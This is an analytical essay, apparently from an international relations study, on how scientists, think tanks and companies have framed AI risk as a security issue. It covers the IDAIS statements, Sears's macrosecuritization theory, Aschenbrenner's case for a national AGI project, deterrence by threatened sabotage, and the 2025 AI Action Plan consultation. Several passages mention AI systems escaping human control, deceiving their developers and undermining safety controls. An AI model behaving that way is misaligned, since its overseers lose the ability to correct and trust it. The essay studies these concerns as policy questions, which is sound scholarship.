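The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior scientists from China and the West. Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first meeting in October 2023. Each of the five meetings has produced a joint statement calling for specific measures.

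| Meeting | What is in danger | From what | Main requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Humanity | Misuse, and systems that escape human control | Registration of powerful models; shutdown of any that cross a red line |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Humanity | Misuse and loss of control | Red lines against self-copying, power seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, serious cyberattacks and deception |
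| Venice, September 2024 | Humanity | Malicious use and loss of control | A global contingency plan; proof of safety before release; research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Human control over AI | Models that deceive their developers | Mandatory safety tests; red lines that an international body can verify |
| London, April 2026 | Critical infrastructure, national security and public health | Criminals, terrorists and lone individuals who use AI | Testing before release and delay of dangerous models; checks on orders for synthetic DNA |

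The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) prints the first statement in English and Chinese, and the two versions differ on the central claim. In the English version, the scientists wrote that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades", while in the Chinese version they wrote that it will. The difference may only be loose translation, but readers of the Chinese version received a firmer warning.

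The scientists' boldest request at Ditchley Park was for governments to be able to terminate a system that crosses a red line, along with every copy. Copies of an openly published model are on computers worldwide, so a state could hardly do this without entering private machines or compelling their owners. That would come close to an extraordinary measure, unless a legislature had already authorized it by law. The other requests, such as registration and independent audits, resemble what regulators already do with medicines and aircraft. The scientists also wanted AI developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety.

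In Beijing the scientists added a means of enforcement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed giving countries access to global markets only if an international audit found that their rules met a common standard. The scientists then presented the plan to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' account in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. This is weak evidence that the officials accepted the plan, because it is an organiser's description of a private meeting and officials can express enthusiasm without committing to anything. In September 2025 a wider group launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which the OECD's AI policy site describes as a request for an international political agreement. The campaigners wanted the agreement by the end of 2026, but in early December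 of that year governments were still discussing principles.

In the Venice statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the scientists addressed the rivalry between the United States and China directly, asking states to treat safety research as a field of cooperation "distinct from broader geostrategic competition". Safety research is difficult to separate from that competition in practice, because a method for making a model obey its developers also makes the model more useful to them. In a statement from Shanghai ten months later, summarised in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*, the scientists turned to new evidence of deception and wrote that some existing systems already had the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' safety controls.

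By April 2026 the scientists had changed what they wanted to protect. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces the full text of the London statement. The signatories expected people with minimal resources to gain some state-level hacking abilities "within the next year", and warned of unprecedented risks to "critical infrastructure and national security". They mentioned loss of control over AI, the main worry in Shanghai, only near the end, among the broader risks ahead. They asked for a legal compact to back up the companies' voluntary promises.

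The London statement is closer to a full securitizing move than its predecessors because it has hostile actors and a deadline. The evidence had changed, since frontier models could by then find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. The scientists may also have learned that governments respond faster to threats to themselves than to threats to the species. Terrorists and criminals also suit a joint Chinese and Western statement because both Washington and Beijing already regard them as enemies.

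### Securitization above the level of the state

Scholars had to extend securitization theory to cover claims about humanity. Early work dealt mostly with what Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritization and Security Constellations*, call the middle level of world politics, where states and other organised groups treat each other as friends or enemies. They argue that the theory focused on this level because such groups can easily present each other as threats, and because a speaker who wants to protect a single person or the whole world has trouble finding an audience.

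Macrosecuritization was their term for securitization above the middle level. During the Cold War, leaders on each side presented dozens of local conflicts as parts of one struggle between two ways of life, so a coup in a small country became a matter of survival for people far away. Campaigns against nuclear weapons and climate change are also macrosecuritizations, with humanity or the planet as the referent object. These campaigns have had no enemy, and no military alliances like those of the Cold War to spread their message, and they have had to persuade one government after another.

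The scientists' statements have the same difficulty. The United Nations can host a discussion of extinction, but only states can close a data centre or inspect a laboratory. Any formal support for protecting humanity therefore has to come from governments whose legal duty is to protect their own citizens.

### Sears's theory of why states fail

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, wrote his doctoral dissertation on why states repeatedly fail to act against dangers that could destroy everyone, a pattern he called macrosecuritization failure. He defended the dissertation at the University of Toronto in October 2022 (Lecavalier and Stiles, 2023). He argued that the great powers decide the outcome between them because no world authority can speak for humanity and act on its behalf.

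Leaders of a great power hear two competing accounts of a dangerous technology. In the one Sears called "humanity securitization", the technology threatens everyone and the remedy is common restraint. In the other, "national securitization", the threat is a rival that might get the technology first, and the remedy is to get it before the rival does. Holding back risks defeat if the rival cheats, while racing risks a catastrophe that may never happen and that would strike the rival too. When leaders fear the rival more than the shared danger, they choose to race, which gives the rival's leaders good reason to be afraid.

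Sears named three variables that decide which account prevails:

- How stable the distribution of power among states is. A rising or declining power makes every advantage look decisive.
- How much power the people making each case have over state audiences, and what interests they have in the outcome. Generals usually have easier access to a president than physicists do.
- What political leaders themselves believe about the threats.

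He studied atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014 onward. Critics later used his theory to argue against Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay calling for an American AGI project.

The atomic case fits the theory well. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, hoping to prevent an arms race. Churchill distrusted him and wanted him watched. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for an international authority that would own or control all dangerous nuclear activity. His opening line, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead", was a clear securitizing move on behalf of humanity.

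The Soviet Union rejected the plan. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed forty-three works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several attribute the plan's failure to early Cold War tension, secrecy, domestic politics and worries about sovereignty. One concludes that Soviet leaders saw the plan as a way to make American superiority permanent. They had some reason to think so, because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. Other studies draw a more hopeful lesson, that a shocking new technology can briefly make very ambitious proposals respectable. For nuclear weapons, they date this period to between 1944 and 1951.

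### What counts as a failure

Sears asked whether states take extraordinary action for the survival of humankind, and found different answers in his three cases. They clearly did not do so on atomic energy. Governments discussed international control but never authorized it, and they built tens of thousands of warheads.

The Biological Weapons Convention is harder to call a failure. It succeeded on acceptance and authorization, since governments agreed to ban an entire class of weapons, signed the treaty in 1972 and brought it into force in 1975. Sears summarized the set as cases of "macrosecuritization (failure)", and the convention is presumably why he put "failure" in brackets. Its record on execution is poor, as the treaty has no system of inspections and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing.

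The convention also raises doubts about the mechanism. Relations between the superpowers were improving around 1970, as the theory requires. But Richard Nixon had already given up American biological weapons in 1969, mainly because his advisers thought they had little military use for a country with nuclear weapons. Leaders may therefore have accepted restraint because they were giving up little, and fear for humanity may have played only a small part. If so, the precedent is a poor guide to frontier AI, which governments and companies expect to be extremely valuable.

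Sears finished writing a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so his evidence predates the extinction statement, all five dialogues and most of the export controls on chips. No great power has since taken extraordinary action to protect humanity from AI. This fits his prediction, but it also fits the simpler explanation that many leaders do not believe the danger is real.

### How the bomb became permanent

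*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the European Journal of International Relations, extends Sears's work to account for the passage of time. It attributes the survival of nuclear weapons to two features of their history.

Early on, many leading scientists thought the atomic bomb endangered everyone and called for international control or even world government. Harry Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered the idea. By the time most people accepted that nuclear war could end civilisation, armies, alliances and budgets depended on the weapons. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma. A society can easily change a technology while it is new but does not yet know what harm it will do, and by the time the harm is clear, the technology is hard to change.

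The other feature is the low yearly probability of disaster. Many people believe nuclear weapons prevent major wars, a benefit that arrives every year. Suppose, for illustration, that deterrence has a 1% chance of failing each year. The chance of at least one failure over *n* years is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 4% over a four-year presidential term and about 63% over a century. A president can reasonably expect to leave office before anything happens, and so can each successor. Present generations enjoy most of the benefit and pass most of the expected harm to later generations and other countries.

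This explanation requires less hostility between states than Sears's does. Even two friendly governments could keep a dangerous technology if each expected the harm to come after it had left office. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, draw a related conclusion from the atomic talks of the 1940s and the climate negotiations of 1987 to 1992. They found that policy makers in a system of separate states tend to "eternalize" global threats. Leaders are unlikely to take emergency action against a danger they regard as permanent.

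The argument about early disagreement fits frontier AI closely, because experts still differ widely on how likely a catastrophe is. The point about yearly probability is less certain to apply. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes dangers that last as long as a situation does, as with nuclear deterrence, from dangers that people face once, during a transition. If developers learn to control very capable AI, the danger may be over. But if the solution arrives in pieces, or stops working as systems change, the risk would recur every year, as it does with nuclear weapons. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to halt the development of superintelligence, compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. One unknown rung will kill everybody, but each rung brings more money, so it is always tempting to climb one more.

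Hatz also collects objections from critics of the nuclear comparison, who point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, that private companies build it and that software is hard to detect. These differences make international control harder than it was in 1946, when governments owned the laboratories and the essential material was a rare metal. They probably also make lock-in worse, because businesses can come to depend on AI in a way they never depended on nuclear weapons.

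### Who speaks for humanity?

Sears wanted governments to adopt "existential security", a policy centred on the survival of humankind. He took its logic from the Copenhagen School, but without Wæver's distrust of security. Hobson and Corry (2023) revived that distrust in *Existential security*. They argued that the policy is itself a securitizing move and might in practice strengthen those who are already powerful.

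Hobson and Corry began with the word "humanity". People disagree about what they want to preserve, are unequally exposed to disasters, and differ greatly in how much they contribute to the danger. Someone has to decide what humanity's interest is, and given existing hierarchies, it will probably be a powerful state or institution. Empires have used violence in the name of civilisation while excluding the people they conquered from it. Hobson and Corry feared that existential security would become the work of "a global security elite".

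They also objected to replacing threats with risks. Governments can drop emergency measures once a threat passes, but there is always another risk, so measures against risks can spread and become permanent. Their example was Bostrom's 2019 "vulnerable world hypothesis", which considers near-total global surveillance as protection against technologies that could let a few people destroy civilisation.

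This objection is stronger against some of the scientists' requests than others. Monitoring large data centres affects a small number of companies and is very different from watching every citizen. The objection is stronger against the Beijing proposal to make market access depend on a common standard, because in practice the countries with the biggest markets would write the standard. A poorer country that had trained no frontier model could lose trade for failing to enforce rules it had little part in making. The Soviet Union distrusted the Baruch Plan for the same reason, so the objection also helps explain why some countries don't agree to proposals meant to protect everyone.

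Leaving humanity out of the argument would not necessarily be safer. If governments speak only of national survival, powerful states still make the decisions, and they consider fewer people's interests. Hobson and Corry credited Sears with forcing scholars to ask what security should mean when dangers cross every border.

### Can national measures protect everyone?

Sears treated national and human security as competitors. Lewis-Jones (2025), writing about nuclear weapons in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, thinks they can overlap. A war that caused a nuclear winter would destroy the states that fought it, so even a government that cares only about its own survival has reason to prevent such a war. Lewis-Jones also argues that existential security will succeed only if states adopt it as part of their national interest.

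There is good evidence that national decisions can protect people in other countries. Nixon's 1969 decision made the world somewhat safer. The works Hatz reviewed include a study of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which became possible once the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from third countries, and a study of American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with rivals. By the same reasoning, an American rule requiring companies to test frontier models for hacking ability would protect people in Brazil and China, whatever its drafters intended.

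The overlap between national interest and humanity's interest depends on leaders believing that the danger would reach their own country even if they won the race. This was fairly easy to see with nuclear weapons after 1949, because both sides had them. With AI, a leader who expects the winner to control the technology will treat racing as protection. Even with nuclear weapons, where the shared danger is plain, states have kept their arsenals for eighty years. Lewis-Jones attributes this partly to nuclear powers coming to see the weapons as part of their identity. This attachment is an obstacle to any appeal to national interest, because a government may misjudge its own interest for a very long time.

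### Britain from Bletchley to the Manchester Compact

Britain has gone further than most countries in taking up the scientists' warning. Hobson and Corry, citing a newspaper report of 25 May 2023, note that the prime minister's office first acknowledged an "existential" risk from AI after Rishi Sunak met the heads of AI companies. The extinction statement came five days later, so it cannot have caused the acknowledgement, though several of the same people were involved in both.

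In November 2023 Sunak hosted a summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight nations, including the United States and China, supported the resulting declaration, according to Digital Watch's *The Bletchley Declaration on AI safety*. The governments wrote of possible "catastrophic" harm but did not mention extinction. They promised to study the risks together and to develop their own risk-based policies. The declaration had unusually broad moral support, but no government took on a binding duty.

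Sunak also founded an AI Safety Institute to test frontier models. In February 2025, under Keir Starmer's government, the technology secretary Peter Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute. Kyle said it would concentrate on dangers such as AI-assisted weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. He also said it would set up a team on criminal misuse with the interior ministry. Days earlier, Britain and the United States had declined to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. British officials complained, among other things, that the declaration did not deal properly with national security.

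The change of name looks like Sears's national account displacing the human one, since Kyle spoke of protecting British citizens from hostile people. But the institute gained no power to compel companies, so no extraordinary measures followed, and its staff kept studying whether humans could lose control of AI. On 29 November 2026 its director and research director wrote to Andy Burnham, by then prime minister, that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model always acts as its developers intend. They also warned that current safety techniques might not work on more capable systems. Faisal (2026) quotes the letter in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*.

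The next day Burnham told the House of Commons Liaison Committee that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" and could soon improve itself without human direction (Self, *Burnham*, 2026). He wanted nations to adopt the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of major economies. It would cover human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026).

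Burnham returned to the shared danger the scientists had described in 2023 and added the urgency their sentence lacked. He had the authority of a head of government, and his own experts had just supplied the evidence. Yet he asked for disclosure and inspection, which belong to ordinary regulation. The committee he addressed could question him but could not authorize a compact. That decision lies with the other G20 members, including the United States and China, which would each have to believe the other was complying.

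## "Situational Awareness" and the think-tank case for a national AGI effort

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, shared some of the fear of the scientists who warned of extinction. They hoped that rival governments would jointly hold back, but he thought the United States had to reach superintelligence before China did. In *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), a 165-page series of essays published that June, he predicted that the American government would take charge of the work by 2027 or 2028. Within a year, two groups with better access to Washington had published their own accounts of AGI as a security problem, but neither asked for a state project to build it.

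### An insider writing to insiders

Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports his account that he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document and that the company regarded this as a leak. He could therefore speak as a former insider who no longer had an employer to protect.

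Leopold Aschenbrenner launched an investment fund for AGI alongside the essay. Aalborg University, which set the essay as required reading for a course, put the fund at more than $1.5 billion. In the last chapter, *Parting Thoughts*, he mentioned a large bet on Nvidia in early 2023, made partly with borrowed money. He predicted a project that would need hundreds of millions of AI chips. His investments give him a financial interest in persuading others, but they also suggest that he believed his own predictions.

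Aschenbrenner wrote mainly for people in his own circle. He thought that perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI laboratories, understood what was coming. He ended the chapter on the government project with "See you in the desert, friends", an allusion to the atomic laboratory at Los Alamos. He referred to officials in the third person, as people who would understand later. Addressing researchers is unusual for a securitizing move, because they cannot authorize a state project. But the project could not run without them, and officials would probably ask them whether the threat was real. He was seeking moral support from researchers and expected formal support from Washington to follow.

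The essay soon reached a wide readership, though no legislature was asked to vote on anything Aschenbrenner wrote. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) recommended it as a synthesis of high-level conversations in Silicon Valley, but warned that it relied on a lot of speculation. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the Marine Corps University Press, urged the military profession to help the "Free World" win the AGI race. In 2026, the Free Press was still quoting Aschenbrenner to introduce an argument about who should control AI.

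### The free world, China and a deadline

The securitizing move is clearest in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, where Aschenbrenner wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" and that "the United States must win". His referent object shifts between an alliance of democracies and one country. When it is the alliance, his argument is a macrosecuritization of the Cold War kind.

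Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence would supply billions of automated scientists, who could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He used the Gulf War of 1991 to show what a technological lead of twenty or thirty years can do. The American-led coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. In his view, a country one to three years ahead in superintelligence might have an equally decisive advantage. It might even find an enemy's nuclear submarines, or use swarms of tiny drones to disable the enemy's missiles.

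The argument's weakest step is from Iraq to China, because China has nuclear weapons and Iraq had none. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. They add that an unfounded fear of losing the deterrent could still make a government quick to attack in a crisis.

Unlike some members of the US-China commission, Aschenbrenner did not claim that China was already racing towards AGI. He expected its leaders to notice later, then outbuild the United States and steal the algorithms. Chinese factories could already make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, and over ten years China had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He thought security at American laboratories was so poor that spies could take whatever else China needed. But he admitted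 that he did not know what the Chinese leadership intended, and relied on its record in Xinjiang and Hong Kong. That record is a good reason to fear a Chinese victory, but much weaker evidence that China will try for one.

Much of Aschenbrenner's argument depends on his short timeline, since a government with twenty years to spare could try diplomacy first. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", expected superintelligence by 2030, and said the laboratories had 12 to 24 months to secure their secrets. Two months later Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that the 2027 date rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. After two more years of rapid progress, the date looks more plausible than it did then.

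Aschenbrenner thought a safety treaty was "fanciful" because the gains from cheating would be too large. In the 1980s the superpowers cut their arsenals but kept thousands of warheads each, so a secret crash programme would have gained little. But if a lead of a few months in AI is decisive, a country could win by cheating once. He therefore wanted the United States to have a lead of about two years, enough to pause for six months if a system looked unsafe. He thought it could offer China a deal once China knew it had lost. This is a serious argument, but it partly assumes that cheating would stay hidden. The computing cluster he described would use about 100 gigawatts of power, and a foreign intelligence service could hardly miss it.

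### A forecast that works as a demand

In the chapter *The Project*, Aschenbrenner described his main claim as "not normative, but descriptive". But he also called the government project "the only way", wrote that starting early would be better than starting late, and told researchers that joining would be their duty. A reader who accepts that the project is inevitable has little reason to look for an alternative, so predicting the project has much the same effect as calling for it.

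Aschenbrenner expected the leading laboratories to merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site and accept constant monitoring and "reduced freedom to leave". Contracts and appropriations are ordinary politics, even at that size, but a merger under government pressure and limits on leaving a job would come much closer to extraordinary measures. He still wanted Congress to keep a check on the project, and suggested Senate confirmation for its main officials, because Congress had not known about the Manhattan Project.

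"Situational Awareness" also argues that if superintelligence is a weapon, no chief executive should command it, and that constitutional government has restrained armies for much longer than any company board has restrained its management. This argument would hold even if the United States had no rival in China or elsewhere. It supports public control of the technology but gives no reason to build it quickly.

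Aschenbrenner expected politics to change as suddenly as it did in March 2020, when the United States shut down within weeks and Congress approved spending worth more than a tenth of national income. He thought the trigger might be a frightening demonstration of AI or the discovery of Chinese spies in an AI lab.

By December 2026, Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts had done much better than his political ones. He had said that models would outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026, and they are now well past that point. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later scorecard, also rates his forecasts on computing and energy above those on political coalitions. The laboratories have not merged, Congress has not appropriated trillions, and no coalition of democracies has formed to build superintelligence. Trump's officials spent much of 2025 loosening the chip controls that Aschenbrenner had praised.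 He expected advances in AI to bring the state in, but so far the companies have stayed private even though the models have advanced roughly on his schedule. His forecast for the government project runs until 2028, so he may still be right.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In a footnote, Aschenbrenner conceded that each side would be tempted to disable the other's computing clusters before it fell permanently behind. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) based a policy on that temptation. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement on extinction, and was also advising Elon Musk's company xAI. Eric Schmidt had chaired the National Security Commission on AI. Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which prepares data for AI developers and won a Pentagon contract for military planning software in the week the paper appeared. Together they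 had standing with scientists, officials and industry. Wang also had a commercial interest in military AI, as did Schmidt, who had invested in drones.

"Superintelligence Strategy" considers how a state would react if a rival were close to building superintelligence. It argues that a rival that lost control of the system would endanger everyone, while one that kept control could dominate everyone else. Either way, the state would have reason to stop the project, and the rival should expect it to try. The paper calls this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

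The attacks they describe would escalate, beginning with spies reading a developer's messages. Hackers or insiders could then secretly sabotage a training run, much as the Stuxnet virus damaged Iranian centrifuges. Open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants would follow, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Burying a large data centre to protect it could make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it would not keep out insiders.

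In this account, any bid for a monopoly on superintelligence, including an American one, threatens the survival of other states. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore rejected the commission's proposal for a Manhattan Project. They argued that China could watch a desert compound by satellite and attack it, and that many of its researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. They wanted the superpowers to agree on the order of escalation, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections, so that no state attacks a data centre that only runs chatbots.

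*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, gives reasons why even a small lead might frighten a rival. A country that automates AI research first could pull ahead quickly and then use its advantage to obstruct everyone else's work. It is much less certain that threats of sabotage would calm that fear. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that better cyber defences would leave missiles as the only credible threat, which would make the standoff very unstable. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a government would risk war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. They think it might do so if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way, but by then an attack might be too late.

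*Superintelligence Strategy* combines exceptional and ordinary measures. Missile strikes on another country's data centres would be an extraordinary measure. Covert sabotage is harder to classify, because American presidents can already order it by signing a finding and informing Congress. Most of the rest is regulation. Hendrycks and colleagues want officials to track AI chips as they track enriched uranium, and companies to protect their models from terrorists. A government could adopt those parts without accepting any of the paper's argument about deterrence.

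### RAND asks for planning

RAND, a research organisation that has advised the American military since the 1940s, asked for much less. On 25 March 2025 Jim Mitre, who directs its work on global and emerging risks, testified to a Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), he told the senators that nobody knew when AGI would arrive, but that it was plausible enough for security officials to plan for it.

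He set out five problems:

- A country might suddenly gain a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack that leaves the other side unable to retaliate.
- The balance of power might shift more slowly as armies and economies adopt AGI.
- Non-experts might get help with building dangerous weapons.
- An AI system might act on its own, outside human control.
- The pursuit of AGI might itself make war more likely.

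Mitre did not present any one country as the enemy. He also told the senators that, in past military innovation, adopting a technology well has mattered more than inventing it first. If that holds for AGI, the argument for a race is much weaker. According to NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of his talk that June, Mitre warned that progress on one problem could worsen another. For instance, a crash programme to obtain the decisive weapon would probably increase the risk of war.

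RAND also runs exercises in which participants respond to an imagined AGI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of these. One person plays the national security adviser, and the participants act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that recommends a response to the president. RAND does not push them towards a single policy. Its volume *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains both Sarah Kreps's case that faster development could make relations between states more stable and Miles Brundage's warning that unrestrained competition risks disaster. RAND's work also does not depend on AGI arriving by a particular date. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd expect advanced AI to transform economies and armies whether companies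 reach AGI soon or much later.

This is risk-based framing, and it does not require a government to break any rules. Paris School scholars would still take an interest, because officials who rehearse AGI crises in simulated National Security Council meetings may come to regard AGI as the council's business, even if no one declares an emergency.

RAND's authority comes partly from its connections. Its president, Jason Matheny, served on the National Security Commission on AI and later worked in the Biden White House. Politico reported in 2023 that RAND had received more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity from Open Philanthropy, a foundation worried about AI catastrophe that has also funded the Center for AI Safety. RAND says it discloses its funders and protects its researchers' independence, and Mitre told the senators that his opinions were his own. The funding helps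 explain why an organisation known for nuclear strategy was studying AGI before most of the government took an interest, though it does not make Mitre's analysis wrong.

### Futerman's case against Aschenbrenner

Gideon Futerman replied to Aschenbrenner in the summer of 2024, using securitization theory and Sears's work. He started from the theory's premise that no issue is a security matter by nature. Nobody would expect a country to bomb a neighbour's coal plant because smoke from it drifted over the border and killed ten people every year, but the country might bomb the launch site of a missile that killed five. People choose to treat some deaths as attacks, and Futerman argued that Aschenbrenner had made a similar choice while presenting it as realism.

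Futerman supported this by counting words. Aschenbrenner mentioned "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. Of his seven uses of "existential", three described the race with China and only one clearly referred to the danger AI poses to humanity. Futerman accepted that Aschenbrenner wanted freedom for everyone, not just Americans, but thought that defending the free world would look much like ordinary national rivalry in practice.

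Futerman next questioned the two-year lead, drawing on Sears's finding that national framings tend to defeat shared restraint. To use the lead for safety, officials would have to stop treating supremacy as essential just as they achieved it. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent because it continued after Germany's effort to build a bomb had failed.

Lastly, Futerman argued that experts help decide which framing wins. Scientists persuaded governments to treat the hole in the ozone layer as a common danger. The physicist Edward Teller, by contrast, helped spread false claims about Soviet capabilities during the debate over missile defence in the 1980s. AI safety researchers had money and held posts in government, so Futerman thought their choice of language could matter a great deal. He concluded that Aschenbrenner was helping to create the race he predicted.

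Some readers objected that a few historical cases prove little about a technology as unusual as AI. Sears's definition of failure also includes failing to reduce the danger, which makes the link between national framing and bad outcomes partly true by definition. Futerman admitted that he had worded this point poorly. The framing also may not cause the outcomes, since hostile governments may be likely both to speak of national survival and to refuse restraint, in which case changing the language would achieve little.

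Another reply was that the rivalry may be real. Aschenbrenner thought researchers could learn to control superintelligence if they had enough time, and that only a lead would give them that time. If he is right about this and about China, racing protects humanity too. Futerman answered that the same premises make war more likely. A nuclear power that expects to lose its deterrent has a strong reason to strike first. For the same reason, both sides might prefer an agreement to a race that neither can safely win.

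The most practical objection concerned the audience. One reader thought political opposition to AI regulation was so strong that national security officials might be the only people who could persuade a Republican administration to act. Futerman replied that Republicans also care about other things, and that testing, technical standards and legal duties do not require an emergency. The same reader expected any approach to security officials to lead almost inevitably to a Manhattan Project. RAND's experience is some evidence against this, since it has briefed senators and rehearsed crises and no such project has followed.

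Futerman argued that AGI might cost so much that only a frightened government would pay for it, so avoiding alarm would delay its development. Private companies have since paid for vast computing clusters, which weakens his argument.

### Would a state AGI project be justified?

Futerman objected to the likely results of national framing. Rita Floyd, a scholar of security ethics, asks more generally when securitization is morally permissible. *Symposium introduction* summarises her theory, which she adapted from the just war tradition. The theory requires five conditions to hold before anyone securitizes an issue, and a state project to build AGI would have difficulty meeting several of them.

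Floyd departs from most securitization scholars in requiring a real threat. The threat must be likely enough and must endanger the survival or essential character of something such as a political order. A Chinese monopoly on superintelligence would probably qualify if it were likely. But the danger depends on China racing and winning, gaining a decisive advantage, and using it for conquest, all of which are uncertain. Uncontrolled AI is a second possible threat, though a strange reason to build AGI faster.

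The thing protected must also deserve protection. Floyd holds that a political order does if it meets its people's basic needs and respects those of outsiders. Liberal democracies have a good claim to meet their own people's needs. Whether the United States respected those of outsiders would depend on how it treated them once it was far ahead. Aschenbrenner proposed sharing the peaceful benefits and promising not to attack, though other countries would have no way to enforce the promise.

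Floyd's condition of right intention requires the speaker to be sincere about protecting whatever he says is in danger. Aschenbrenner's investments do not show that he fails to meet this condition, because a person can profit from a belief he sincerely holds. A president who used the project mainly to reward friendly companies would fail to meet it.

Proportionality is harder to satisfy. The expected good must outweigh the expected harm, and Floyd counts only the good of removing the threat. New medicines and economic growth, which feature in many arguments for AGI, therefore do not count. The project's expected harms are the risks of war and loss of control, and the limits on researchers' freedom.

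Securitization must also have a better chance of success than less harmful alternatives, and the case for the project is weakest on this point. Aschenbrenner gave treaties a few sentences and dismissed an indefinite pause in one. He discussed regulation at more length but thought it would be too slow for an intelligence explosion. Better security at the laboratories would address his fear of theft without merging the laboratories. Hendrycks and colleagues also argue, plausibly, that the project might fail outright because China would sabotage it.

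Floyd adds that officials must then use measures that fit the threat, do as little harm as possible, respect certain human rights, and stop once the threat has gone. In a race for superintelligence, the threat has no obvious end, because a government can always fear that its rival is catching up. Aschenbrenner expected companies to return to civilian work after "the initial peril has passed", but did not say who would decide that it had.

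The criminologist Ian Loader doubts that Floyd's conditions will restrain people in practice. He observes that those who securitize an issue often deny doing so, and might therefore deny that the conditions apply to them. Aschenbrenner could do the same, since he claimed only to describe what was coming.

Even a project that met all five conditions would be permissible but not required. Floyd argues in *When Is Securitization Morally Required* that securitization becomes a duty only as a last resort. The United States and China have not yet tried a verified agreement on superintelligence, so on her account Aschenbrenner's appeal to duty came too early, even if he was right about the threat.

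## AI companies' appeals to national security in the 2025 AI Action Plan consultation

Aschenbrenner expected the US government to take charge of the leading AI companies. In early 2025, the government instead invited proposals from them and others. On 6 February the White House science office published a notice in the Federal Register (2025) asking what a national plan for AI should contain, with a deadline of 15 March. An archive kept by NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, holds 10,068 responses. In theirs, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon cited national security in asking for particular laws, permits and exemptions.

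Officials had already made clear which answers they hoped for. In January 2025, Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI and made it policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". In the consultation notice, officials asked how to keep burdensome rules from holding companies back. OpenAI put that policy statement at the top of its submission, and Google quoted it on the first page of its own. Like the AI commission reporting to Congress, the companies were addressing officials who already agreed with much of what they said.

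### Five companies and their requests

OpenAI (2025) came closest to a full securitizing move. It named an enemy, a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and warned that the American lead was narrow and shrinking. It wanted to protect "democratic AI" and people's freedom to use AGI. OpenAI wrote that this freedom needed protection from both autocratic powers and "layers of laws and bureaucracy", so it presented American lawmaking as a threat too.

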